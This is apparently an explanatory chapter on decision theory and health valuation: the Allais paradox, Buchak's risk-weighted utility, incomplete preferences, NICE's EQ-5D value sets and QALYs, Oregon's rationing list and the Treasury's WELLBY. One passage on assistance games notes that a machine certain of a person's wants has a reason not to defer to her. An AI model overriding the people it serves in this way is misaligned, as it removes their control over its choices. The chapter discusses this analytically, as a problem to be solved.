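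Noise of this kind cannot explain the Nairobi results. In both of Allais's own pairs, the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one is 0.11u(100) − 0.10u(500) − 0.01u(0). If people made random errors of the same size in both pairs, the same share would take the safer option in each.

### Is choosing A and D a mistake?

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, chose A and D when Allais put the problem to him in Paris in 1952. He later wrote the lotteries out as tickets, saw that tickets 12–100 made no difference, and switched from D to C. He concluded that he had corrected an error.

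Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether other people react in the same way. They asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026). In the online experiment, 75 per cent of people wanted to follow independence, and 25 per cent wanted to follow a rule that the researchers had designed as its opposite. When shown choices that broke a rule they had picked, people changed 31 per cent of those choices to follow the rule, whether it was independence or its opposite. In the laboratory, however, people were more willing to correct violations of transitivity than violations of its opposite.

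People like independence in the abstract, but there is no evidence that they regard their own violations as mistakes. Bayle and colleagues suggest that many don't recognise a violation even when someone points it out, because the rule involves lotteries within lotteries. They also cite experiments in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's argument. This doesn't show that the violations are reasonable, because people can persist in an error.

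Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) argues that they are reasonable. Buchak adds a risk function, r, to the usual utilities and probabilities. It describes how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better. The value of a lottery is the utility of its worst outcome plus, for each better outcome in turn, the gain in utility over the previous one multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, and a 50 per cent chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the gain in utility.

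Suppose a cautious person has utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for 100 million and 2 for 500 million. Her values are

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

She chooses A and D. With the same utilities and r(p) = p, she would have chosen B over A, because B has an expected utility of 1.09. Buchak holds that people can reasonably care about how a lottery's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. Savage compares the table column by column, but the spread is a property of a whole row. Ticket 1 is all that keeps B from being a certain win, whereas with D she would probably have won nothing anyway.

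Economists had already been using the same formula, called rank-dependent utility, to describe how people choose. Gneezy and colleagues point out that it allows for the effect of the stakes. With r(p) = p², a person chooses A and D whenever the larger prize has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of the smaller one. Five times a small sum is worth nearly five times as much to most people, which is above this range, so they take the riskier option in both pairs, as most of the students did at low stakes. When the smaller prize is already a fortune, five times as much money has much less than five times the utility, so the ratio can fall within the range and lead people to choose A and D.

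When a decision comes in stages, Buchak's cautious chooser can plan one choice and then make another. Suppose she first learns whether her ticket is one of 12–100, which pay 100 million. If it isn't, she can either take 100 million or gamble on having one of tickets 2–11, which would pay 500 million. Beforehand she plans to take the 100 million, because that plan amounts to A and gambling amounts to B. But once she knows her ticket is among the first eleven, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her and the 100 million only 1, so she will gamble. She would therefore pay in advance to have the later choice removed, which a person who maximises expected utility would never do here. Buchak's defenders can answer that it is sensible to bind yourself if you care about the plan as a whole.

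Another approach keeps independence and changes the outcomes. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), utility depends on what a person gets and on what she would have got by choosing differently. Winning nothing after refusing a certain 3,000 is then a different outcome from winning nothing in a lottery that she would probably have lost either way. With the outcomes separated like this, the common-ratio choices fit expected utility again. Maurice used cowardice in a similar way to make his circular preferences transitive. The approach suits people who would mind having turned down a sure thing, but not those who choose A and D without expecting any regret.

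The argument for correcting these choices therefore depends on one premise, that the value of what one ticket pays cannot depend on what the other tickets would have paid. Buchak denies this premise, which Savage found obvious. When a lottery decides who gets a benefit, some people have a further reason to deny it, which is fairness. Someone who has worked through the table and still prefers A and D has made no mistake in logic or arithmetic, and we can represent her preferences with two functions, u and r.

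### Two careers and a small pay rise

Amara has two job offers, one to teach in a village school and one to study whales from a research ship. After weeks of thought, she doesn't prefer either. The school then raises its offer by £500 a year. She would be glad of the money, but she still doesn't prefer either job.

This shows that the offers were not tied. If they had been, then by transitivity the school with an extra £500 would have beaten the whales, because it beats the school without it, just as a discount of a pound is enough to decide between two identical kettles. Philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement test. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. A slightly better chance of helping to defeat the Nazis would not have settled his choice either.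 Wang has the same trouble with a lower-stakes choice between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings.

Amara's preferences are therefore incomplete. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On his view, Amara can use reason to rule out a third, worse job but not to choose between these two, so she can simply take the one she wants. He also thought refusing to compare can be part of valuing something properly, and that a person who would put a price on a friendship doesn't fully understand what friendship is.

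Ruth Chang thinks the jobs are comparable after all, but that neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". A job on a research ship could be so dull and badly paid that the school is clearly better, and it could then be improved in tiny steps until it became the job Amara has been offered. Chang finds it hard to believe that one tiny step could turn two comparable jobs into incomparable ones. Critics answer that similar reasoning would prove that removing one grain at a time can never use up a heap of sand. Chang also holds that people in Amara's position can give themselves a reason to choose an option by committing to it. Wang agrees that deliberation can produce a preference where there was none, even if the person learns no new facts.

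A minority of philosophers reply that one job is better for Amara, or the two are exactly equal, and she just can't tell which. This would explain why the £500 pay rise makes no difference, since her estimate could be off by much more than that. Wang answers that Sartre's student would still have found his choice hard if he could have predicted exactly what would follow from each option. This answer is not conclusive, because the student could still have been unsure how much each consequence should count. The dispute matters less for utility theory, because completeness is a condition on preferences. Even if one job is better for Amara, she may not yet have a preference between them, and that doesn't seem to be a mistake.

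### A set of utility functions

We can represent Amara's preferences with several utility functions, one for each acceptable way of weighing what she cares about. She prefers one option to another only if every function gives it a higher value. Two invented functions are enough to show how this works.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| School | 60 | 50 |
| School with £500 more | 61 | 51 |
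| School with £15,000 more | 75 | 65 |
| Whales | 50 | 60 |
| Call centre | 20 | 20 |

Both functions rank the call centre last, and both count the £500 as an improvement. They rank the school and the whales in opposite orders, even after the £500 rise. With a rise of £15,000, both would rank the job offering it above the other. Tossing a coin between the two original offers has an expected utility of 55 on both functions, so Amara has no preference between the coin and either job.

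In general, if U is the set of functions, then

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most doubtful of the axioms, and in 1962 he studied what happens without it. He showed that, under certain conditions, a single function can still assign higher expected utility to whichever option a person prefers. But the function also ranks pairs between which she has no preference, so nobody could work out her preferences from the function alone. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if incomplete preferences satisfy independence, transitivity and a suitable form of continuity, a set of functions captures them exactly, as in the formula above.

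Marta's assistant also had two utility functions, but one of them was what she had meant, so it gave each a probability and took an average. Amara's case differs because neither of her functions is the single right one. Requiring both functions to agree also removes the problem of units, since multiplying the second by ten would change nothing.

A set of functions often leaves Amara with more than one acceptable option, and she still has to choose. *The Specification Trap* makes this objection to machines that keep several objectives separate. It argues that the method only postpones the comparison, because to act, the machine must weigh the objectives, pick at random, or ask somebody. A careless series of choices can also leave her worse off. She might give up the school with the extra £500 for the whales, since she doesn't prefer either, and then give up the whales for the school without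 the £500. She can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down and never accepting anything worse.

### When people have to choose

Most experiments on preferences make people pick one of the options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people leave pairs of gambles unranked. About 40 per cent of participants did so, though not often. Participants were less consistent when they had to choose.

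In 2025 Benavoli and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation of how this can happen. Suppose somebody insists that Amara choose, and she combines her two functions with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. She has no fixed weight in mind, so w varies a little from one occasion to the next. The school beats the whales by 10 on the first function and loses by 10 on the second, so she picks the school whenever

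10w − 10(1 − w) > 0,

that is, whenever w is more than one half. If w averages 0.6 and typically varies by about 0.1 either way (a standard deviation of 0.1), she will pick the school about 84 per cent of the time and the whales about 16 per cent.

Amara has made no mistakes, but an observer who assumes that she has one utility function will conclude that she prefers the school and chooses wrongly one time in six. She never picks the call centre, because both of her functions rank it last. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the weights vary slightly in this way, forced choices look almost exactly like those of someone with a single utility function who judges it with random error. The apparent error is largest when the functions disagree most. The result depends on the weight varying at random. Someone who always used a weight of 0.6 would look perfectly consistent, though she too would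 have had no preference before being forced to choose.

In assistance games like those that Marta and her software played, forcing Amara to choose makes her look prone to error. A machine that is certain what she wants then has a reason not to defer to her. If she can instead answer "neither", and the machine learns a set of functions from her answers, no other move is better than deferring to her, as long as she makes no real errors. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually collect preferences by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the two are incomparable.

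Adding that answer to the form may not be enough. Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell incomparable options from tied ones, or from options they are unsure about. Choices alone reveal even less. Choosing a trip to Lisbon, like Nadia's choice of the injection, might be arbitrary, and Wang adds that even a real preference might have formed only after further thought.

### Agents with a single objective

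Wang also argues that AI agents built to optimise cannot recognise a hard choice. The software that plans a self-driving car's path scores each possible path for things like safety, comfort and progress. It adds up the scores, using weights set by engineers, and picks the path with the best total. Because any set of totals can be completely ranked, the software always finds a winner or a tie and cannot register that two paths are incomparable.

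Wang extends the argument to machines that keep their objectives separate and list every option that no other option beats on all counts. Such a list can contain hard choices, but also ties and very easy choices. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on it, since eating the cake is better on one count. We can't identify hard choices from a machine's uncertainty either. If it gives two options equal probabilities of being best, they might be incomparable or tied, or the machine might lack information.

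Wang's suggested remedy closely resembles Amara's set of functions. An agent would contain several acceptable scoring models with slightly different weights, and would treat a choice as hard when the models ranked the options differently. A small improvement to one option would usually leave the rankings in conflict, as the small improvement test requires. Wang has not built such an agent. Someone would also have to decide which weights are acceptable, a value judgement that the models cannot supply.

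The argument is harder to apply to language models, because they can generate text that calls a choice hard. Wang regards this as predicting what a person would say rather than weighing real options, and doubts that the predictions would be accurate, because records of people's choices rarely distinguish hard choices from ties. But an accurate warning that most people would find the choice hard could help someone asking for advice, however the model produced it.

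It isn't always useful for a machine to stop at a hard choice. Wang accepts that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. When there is more time to decide, analysts can rule out the worse options and leave people to choose among the rest. Researchers in the United States simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it lengthens journeys and puts the organs at greater risk. The researchers discarded every rule that another rule beat on all measures and left the choice among the rest to the people who make transplant policy.

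## How England's medicines assessor turns states of health into numbers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund. It evaluates around 70 medicines a year and recommends 91 per cent of them, according to its *Annual report and accounts 25 to 26*. It has to compare drugs that give cancer patients a few more months of life with drugs that prevent migraines, because the same budget pays for both. To do this, it assigns a number to every state of health that a short questionnaire can describe.

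### Five answers

The questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, comes from EuroQol, a non-profit research foundation. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For each of these, people tick the statement that best fits their health that day. The statements about mobility in EuroQol's *Health Questionnaire* (2009) run from "I have no problems in walking about", through slight, moderate and severe problems, to "I am unable to walk about".

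Researchers number the answers from 1 to 5 and write them in a row. Someone who has slight trouble walking, no trouble washing, slight trouble with usual activities, moderate pain and slight anxiety has the profile 21232. Full health is 11111 and the worst state is 55555. Five questions with five answers each give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles.

An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, offered three answers per question and so had only 243 profiles. People with minor complaints often ticked "no problems" because the next answer seemed too strong. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compared two national surveys and found that 59.6 per cent of adults reported no problems at all in 2014, when there were three answers, and 44.6 per cent in 2017, when there were five. The surveys questioned different people, but the nation's health is very unlikely to have declined that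 much in three years, so the extra answers probably explain much of the drop.

A profile leaves out a lot that could matter to a patient. None of the questions is about hearing, sleep or appearance, so hearing loss affects the profile only if it causes a problem the questions do cover, such as anxiety or difficulty with usual activities. NICE's committees can accept another measure if a company shows that the EQ-5D works badly for a particular condition.

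### Ten years against seven

A profile only describes a state of health. To find out how good or bad the state is, researchers ask members of the public to trade length of life against quality, a method they call the time trade-off. Suppose Helen, one of the people they interview, imagines living for ten years with profile 21232 and then dying. The interviewer asks whether she would prefer a shorter life in full health, and varies its length until she has no preference. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* describes the same steps in a study of a blistering skin disease. If Helen settles on seven years, the value v of the state follows from

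10 × v = 7 × 1, so v = 0.7.

Nadia's utilities came from gambles, so they partly reflected her attitude to risk. The time trade-off involves no gambles, but its results depend on people's attitudes to time. The equation assumes that ten years in a state are worth exactly ten times as much as one. A father with a young son might refuse to give up any of his ten years because he wants to see the boy grow up, though he would give up ten years out of forty to be free of pain. His refusal gives the painful state a value of 1, the same as full health. People who care little about the distant future give up years more readily, because the years they lose are the last ones, so their answers give the state too low a value.

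The scale sets full health at 1 and being dead at 0. Unlike the zero on Nadia's scale, this one can't be arbitrary, because NICE multiplies the values by years. It therefore counts two years at 0.4 the same as one year at 0.8, which makes sense only if a year at 0 adds no value.

### States judged worse than death

Death is set at 0, so any state that people consider worse than being dead must have a negative value, as *Drop Dead* (2020) points out. Suppose Helen would rather die at once than live for ten years with profile 55555. The ordinary question can't measure how bad she thinks that life is, because she would prefer even zero years of healthy life to it.

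The interviewer therefore adds ten healthy years at the start. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, set out this procedure in their plan for a new British study. Helen now compares a life of ten healthy years followed by ten years with 55555 against a shorter life spent entirely in full health. If she has no preference when the shorter life lasts four years, then

10 × 1 + 10 × v = 4, so v = −0.6.

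The lowest answer she can give is no healthy years, which makes v equal to −1. Some people may think a state is worse than that, so the researchers' statistical model treats −1 as "−1 or lower".

A negative value means that keeping someone alive in that state counts as a loss. When Cheng and colleagues applied the new British values to the 2017 survey, 1.2 per cent of adults scored below zero. The survey covered people in private households who were well enough to take part. The scores reflect what other people said about imagined lives, so they don't show that the adults who scored below zero would rather be dead.

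### From interviews to a table

Researchers use such answers to build a value set, a table or formula that turns every profile into a number. For the new UK value set, reported in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, mostly by video. Each person valued ten states, then saw the ranking their answers implied. The researchers excluded any answers that people said they would reconsider.

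The interviews covered only 102 of the 3,125 states. The researchers estimated the rest by assuming that each problem subtracts a fixed amount from 1, as ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains. Suppose the table subtracts 0.05 for slight trouble walking, 0.05 for slight trouble with usual activities, 0.10 for moderate pain and 0.08 for slight anxiety. Profile 21232 then has a value of 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The table needs only 20 amounts, four for each question.

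This method assumes that moderate pain lowers a health state's value by the same amount whether or not the person is also severely depressed. Rowen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that a more complicated formula was needed, and that estimating every possible combination of effects would take an unmanageable number of health states. Cheng and colleagues cite critics who doubt that researchers have tested such assumptions well enough.

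The value set also averages the answers of people who disagree. Suppose five people value the same state at 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and −1. The mean is 0.34, lower than four of the five answers. If the interview had allowed answers down to −2 and the fifth person had given that answer, the mean would have been 0.14, while the median would have stayed at 0.7. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, propose using the median, or another fixed position in the ranking of people, because it requires only the order of their welfare. An average requires much more, including that a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as one from 0.6 to 0.8. Both economists had helped to oversee the new value set. Their alternative also has a drawback, because the median in this example would be the same however bad the fifth person thought the state was.

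NICE had wanted for years to replace its old values, which came from interviews in the early 1990s. In 2018, other researchers published a value set for England based on the five-answer questionnaire. Independent reviewers criticised its data, partly because many answers clustered at easy numbers such as 0.5, 0 and −1, and because some people gave worse states higher values than better ones. The researchers disputed the criticisms, but NICE kept the old values and called for a new study.

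| | Old UK values | New UK values |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 3 | 5 |
| Possible states | 243 | 3,125 |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Average over all possible states | 0.137 | 0.322 |

The worst states have similar values in the old and new sets, but the states in between have higher values on average in the new one. This is partly because the old formula subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with at least one answer at the worst level, which included 211 of the 243 states. Pain still counts for the most, but anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, published by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation.

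### From a value to a decision

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health, or a longer time in worse health of equal value. Ten years at 0.72 make 7.2 QALYs. To find out what a new drug achieves, researchers give the questionnaire to patients, often in a clinical trial, and convert their answers with the value set. They then model how long patients would spend in each state of health with the new drug and with existing care. NICE compares the extra cost with the extra benefit:

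cost per QALY = (cost of new treatment − cost of existing care) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with existing care).

Suppose patients with profile 21232 will live ten years whatever happens, and a new drug raises their average value from 0.72 to 0.82. Each gains 10 × 0.1 = 1 QALY. If the drug adds £30,000 to the cost of a patient's care over the ten years, the cost per QALY is £30,000. (This leaves out the discount that NICE applies to later costs and benefits.)

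Whether that is good value depends on a threshold, which rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. NICE expects the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines, or new uses of medicines, each year. For severe conditions, committees can also multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. The lower weight applies, for instance, if patients with the condition can expect to lose between 12 and 18 QALYs compared with other people. It would reduce the example drug's cost to £25,000 per QALY.

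So Helen's answer about seven healthy years affects what the health service will pay for a drug she may never take. If the new value set had put the improved state at 0.77 instead of 0.82, the gain would have been half a QALY, and each QALY would have cost £60,000.

### New values for the same patients

NICE adopted the new value set on 27 August 2026. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, had recalculated 39 decisions that NICE published between 2016 and 2024 to see what difference the new values would make. They replaced the old values with the new ones and changed nothing else. They converted the values using a survey in which about 50,000 people had answered both versions of the questionnaire.

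| Treatments | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other treatments that lengthen life | 11 | Up in 7 cases, down in 4 | Down in 7 cases, up in 4 |
| Other treatments that improve life without lengthening it | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

Two hypothetical treatments show why the results differ. One gives cancer patients two more years of life, in a state valued at 0.5 under the old system. The other treats a skin disease and raises patients' health from 0.5 to 0.7 for five years, without changing how long they live. Suppose the new system changes 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.7 to 0.78, and each treatment costs an extra £30,000.

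| | QALYs, old values | QALYs, new values | Cost per QALY, old | Cost per QALY, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra years | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 | £30,000 | About £23,100 |
| Five better years | 5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1 | 5 × (0.78 − 0.65) = 0.65 | £30,000 | About £46,200 |

With the new values, the cancer drug's cost per quality-adjusted life year is now below NICE's threshold range and the skin treatment's is above it, though no patient's health has changed. The new values are higher and closer together. Without the cancer drug the patients would be dead, which is valued at 0, so each extra year adds the full value of their health state, and that value has risen. The skin treatment adds only the difference between two health states, which has shrunk.

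The new values keep full health at 1 and death at 0 but change the numbers between them, which changes how much length of life is worth relative to its quality. Doubling every number, with full health at 2 and death still at 0, would have left the comparison between the treatments the same. Biz and colleagues also found pairs of health states that the old and new values rank in opposite orders.

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes the new values as a more accurate picture of what people care about today. They come from more recent interviews and more careful checks, which is a good reason to prefer them. But Cheng and colleagues point out that there is no independent standard for testing a value set, and that two sets can differ because of their questions, interview methods or statistical models. When they scored the same 7,169 people with the new UK values and the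 rejected English values from 2018, the averages were nearly identical, at 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who rated their own health as very bad, they were 0.243 and 0.313. The higher cost per QALY of migraine drugs is therefore poor evidence that the British care less about migraines now than in the 1990s.

Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the drug companies' trade association checked 71 past appraisals and found the same pattern, and a risk that some medicines would become unavailable or harder to get. NICE expects no significant harm to patients' access, because the QALY gains from most of the affected treatments were very small and a modest price cut could restore their value for money.

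This is plausible for a drug that replaces something almost as expensive. Suppose a £5,000 drug replaces care costing £4,000 and adds 0.05 QALYs. The extra £1,000 works out at £20,000 per QALY. If the QALY gain falls by 37.5 per cent, the company can restore that ratio by cutting the price by 7.5 per cent, to £4,625. But if the drug replaces nothing, its full price is an extra cost, and the company would have to cut that price by 37.5 per cent. Outsiders cannot check NICE's forecast because it is based on confidential prices.

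### Judging a life from outside

Helen may never have had chronic pain. People who imagine an illness or disability tend to think of what they would lose and forget how much they might adapt. Patients often rate their own condition higher than the public does.

The usual defence of asking the public is that taxpayers fund the health service and any of them could need it. The sample also included people with health problems. Using patients' own ratings would make cures count for less when patients have adapted to their condition, which many critics would dislike. If those patients rate their lives at 0.9, a complete cure adds only 0.1 a year, whereas with the public's rating of 0.6 it would add 0.4. The public's lower ratings therefore help treatments for chronic illness qualify for funding.

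That gives patients a reason to welcome the public's numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers correct measures of welfare. A hedonist has to prefer evidence about how patients feel. A defender of the desire account could give more weight to Helen's wish not to lose her mobility, though it is unclear why her wish should determine the value of somebody else's life. One alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, as the British Treasury does.

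### Disabled people's added years

In the 2017 survey, adults whose activities were limited by a long-standing illness averaged 0.686 on the new values, and everyone else averaged 0.956. A drug that gives ten more years of life would therefore produce 6.86 QALYs per person in the first group and 9.56 in the second. At £30,000 per QALY, it would be worth paying up to £205,800 per person for the first group and £286,800 for the second. Critics object that this treats a disabled person's life as less worth saving.

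NICE can reply that it assesses treatments for whole groups of patients with a condition and does not rank individuals. A wheelchair user with pneumonia gets the same antibiotics as anyone else. But this reply fails when the treated condition is disabling, because every patient's extra years then count for less. Severity weights can make up the difference, since 0.686 × 1.7 is about 1.17, but only for conditions that cause a large enough loss of QALYs.

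The problem is hard to avoid on a single scale. If relieving severe pain counts as a benefit, a year in severe pain has to score lower than a year without it, so saving the life of someone who will remain in pain has to score lower than saving the life of someone who won't. An assessor could avoid this by counting every added year of life as 1 and using the value set only for improvements in years that patients would have lived anyway. Disabled people's added years would then count the same as anyone else's. But a drug that gave someone an extra year in severe pain would score the same as one that gave the same person an extra year in good health, and almost any patient would prefer the second.

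The new value set helps some disabled people and harms others. It generally gives a higher value to years in poor health, so treatments that extend disabled people's lives count for more, while treatments that improve those years count for less. NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) accepts that the change is likely to have "a disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, and lists multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among the conditions that could be affected. It adds that other disabled people are likely to gain, including people with cancer, which counts as a disability in British equality law. NICE also promises to train committees to recognise the problem and use their existing discretion. This will help only if committees depart from the usual threshold, which they are not required to do.

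### Choosing for oneself and for everyone

In the time trade-off, Helen answers a question about her own life. She might answer differently if asked, as a citizen, how the health service should divide its money. For example, she might be unwilling to give up many of her own years to avoid pain, but still want the service to help the people in the worst pain first.

OHE reports that when researchers ask the public about care at the end of life, many people would put improving patients' quality of life ahead of extending their lives. The new value set, which also comes from the public, shifts NICE's calculations towards extending life. OHE doesn't regard the answers as contradictory, because the questions are different. But NICE needs an answer to the question about the health service, and the value set is based on answers to the one about Helen's own life.

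NICE accounts for the citizen's point of view separately, by giving extra weight to severe conditions. This is sensible in principle, since interviews about people's own health cannot reveal how much priority the worst-off should get. But OHE says its research found that the current weights do not match the public's priorities well. NICE reports that switching to the new value set would have changed the weight in only 2 of 57 past decisions, lowering it from 1.7 to 1.2 in both.

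### Oregon's list

In the American state of Oregon, such calculations conflicted much more publicly with people's sense of what matters. The state wanted to extend public health insurance to more poor residents and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. In 1990 a state commission drafted a list of some 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, ranked by cost relative to benefit. It estimated the benefits partly from a telephone survey in which residents rated states of health. The list put capping a tooth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill, and splints for jaw pain above removing an inflamed appendix.

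An invented example shows how this can happen. A $40 tooth cap that improves a patient's health by 0.1 for four years produces 0.4 QALYs, at $100 each. A $4,500 operation that gives a dying woman 40 healthy years produces 40 QALYs, at $112.50 each. The operation ranks lower because dentists could cap 112 teeth for the same money and produce nearly 45 QALYs, not because one tooth matters more than one life.

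After an outcry, the commission withdrew the list. Some defenders of the method blamed crude data on costs and benefits. David Hadorn, a physician, argued in 1991 that the problem was more fundamental, because the method conflicted with the duty people feel to rescue anyone whose life is in danger, even when spending the same money on minor complaints would produce more total benefit. That duty resembles Clara's refusal to trade a death against any number of headaches, but it is easier to defend because it concerns an identified person who will die without help rather than a tiny risk.

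NICE is less exposed to this problem because it compares each treatment with a threshold instead of ranking them all, and both of these treatments would pass easily. For its second list, in 1991, Oregon's commission first sorted treatments into broad categories, with most of the life-saving ones near the top, and then moved individual treatments by hand. The federal government rejected that list in 1992, saying that its use of the public's ratings of life with a disability could discriminate against disabled people. Oregon removed the ratings and won approval in 1993.

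## How the British Treasury prices a point of life satisfaction

NICE's numbers come from people like Helen, who imagine being ill, but the British Treasury has adopted a method that starts from what people report about their own lives. Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Researchers estimate how much difference a job or a quiet street makes by comparing the answers of people who have one with those of similar people who don't, so nobody has to say how much these things are worth to them.

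A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Raising one person's score from 6 to 8 for a year produces two WELLBYs, and so does raising twenty people's scores by 0.1 each. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends pricing each WELLBY at £13,000, in 2019 prices, so that officials can compare gains in life satisfaction with costs in pounds. The document supplements the Green Book, the government's manual for judging whether spending is worthwhile.

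### Two routes to £13,000

One route starts from the QALY, which the Treasury already valued at £70,158 in 2019 prices, based on surveys of what people would pay to reduce risks to life. This is about twice the top of NICE's current threshold range. To convert the value of a QALY into a value per point, officials needed the difference in life satisfaction between a year in full health and a year no better than being dead. People with no health problems report about 8 on average. The score at which life stops being worth living is much less certain. People in one small British study put it at about 2, but more people report 2 or lower than take their own lives, so officials settled on 1. A QALY is therefore worth seven points, and a point is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

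The other route starts from income. An extra £1,000 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so economists usually relate life satisfaction to the logarithm of income:

life satisfaction = a + β × ln(income) + other factors.

At an income of M, one more pound adds β/M points, so a point is worth M/β pounds. The Treasury set M to average earnings of £30,673 and took β = 1.96 from a study by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, so a point came to £15,649. It rounded this to £16,000 and its other estimate to £10,000, and recommended the midpoint, £13,000.

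Other reasonable assumptions would have produced very different prices.

| Assumption | Price of a WELLBY, 2019 prices |
|---|---|
| A life no better than death scores 0 | £8,770 |
| It scores 1 (the Treasury's choice) | £10,023 |
| It scores 2 | £11,693 |
| The income effect β is 1.96 (the Treasury's choice) | £15,649 |
| β is 0.35 | About £80,000 |

The last figure comes from *Wellbeing discussion paper* (MacLennan and Stead, 2021), which reviews the options for the Treasury. It reports that values of β between 0.35 and 0.50 are considered the most robust estimates of the long-run effect of extra income. If money does so little for life satisfaction, it takes a lot of money to match one point. But £80,000 for a point would be more than the government pays for a year of healthy life, and MacLennan and Stead rejected it largely for that reason. Keeping government figures consistent is sensible,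 but it means that the evidence on income did not determine the price.

The midpoint isn't fully consistent either. At £13,000 a point, the seven points in a QALY are worth £91,000, so the same improvement in health is worth 30 per cent more when officials measure it in life satisfaction. HM Treasury limits the problem by telling officials to use QALYs wherever they have direct evidence on health, and not to count the same benefit twice.

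### A small appraisal

To update the price, officials multiply it by the ratio of current prices to 2019 prices, and then by the ratio of current real GDP per person to its 2019 level, raised to the power 1.3. Prices rose by a little over a quarter between 2019 and 2025 and real GDP per person hardly changed, so a WELLBY is now worth roughly £16,500. The range of £10,000 to £16,000 becomes about £12,700 to £20,300.

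Imagine that a council is considering a befriending scheme for 200 lonely people, which would cost £1.7 million at the start. A trial elsewhere raised participants' life satisfaction by an average of 0.2 points for three years. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The scheme produces 200 × 0.2 = 40 WELLBYs a year.
2. At £16,500 each, these are worth £660,000 a year.
3. Benefits in later years count for slightly less. At the rate of 1.5 per cent a year in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the three years are worth £660,000 × (1 + 0.9852 + 0.9707), or about £1.95 million.

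The scheme therefore passes, since its benefits exceed its cost by about £250,000. At the low price, the benefits would be only £1.5 million, and the scheme would fail.

Under its 2021 guidance, the Treasury discounts future wellbeing at 1.5 per cent a year, the same rate it uses for health. It discounts most other benefits at 3.5 per cent, partly because people are likely to be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Officials assume that an extra point of life satisfaction will matter as much then as it does now.

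The method suits lasting changes that people notice. One trip to the cinema, or a slightly safer road, is unlikely to change how anyone rates their life as a whole, even if it is well worth having.

The government rewrote the Green Book in February 2026 but kept the method. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) defines the WELLBY and refers officials to the separate wellbeing guidance for its latest value. In June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she replied that the February edition had reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing, but she announced no update, so the 2021 price still stands.

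### Two towns

Setting any single price per point means assuming that every step on the scale is the same size, so that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. It also means assuming that people use the scale in the same way, so that one person's 6 means the same as another's. HM Treasury acknowledges both assumptions.

The equal-step assumption can change which of two populations ranks as more satisfied. In the invented town of Aston, everyone answers 5. In Barton, also invented, half the people answer 1 and the other half 10. Barton has the higher average answer, 5.5 against 5. But if the steps get smaller towards the top, so that people's satisfaction is the square root of the number they give, Aston has the higher average satisfaction, √5 = 2.24 against (√1 + √10)/2 = 2.08.

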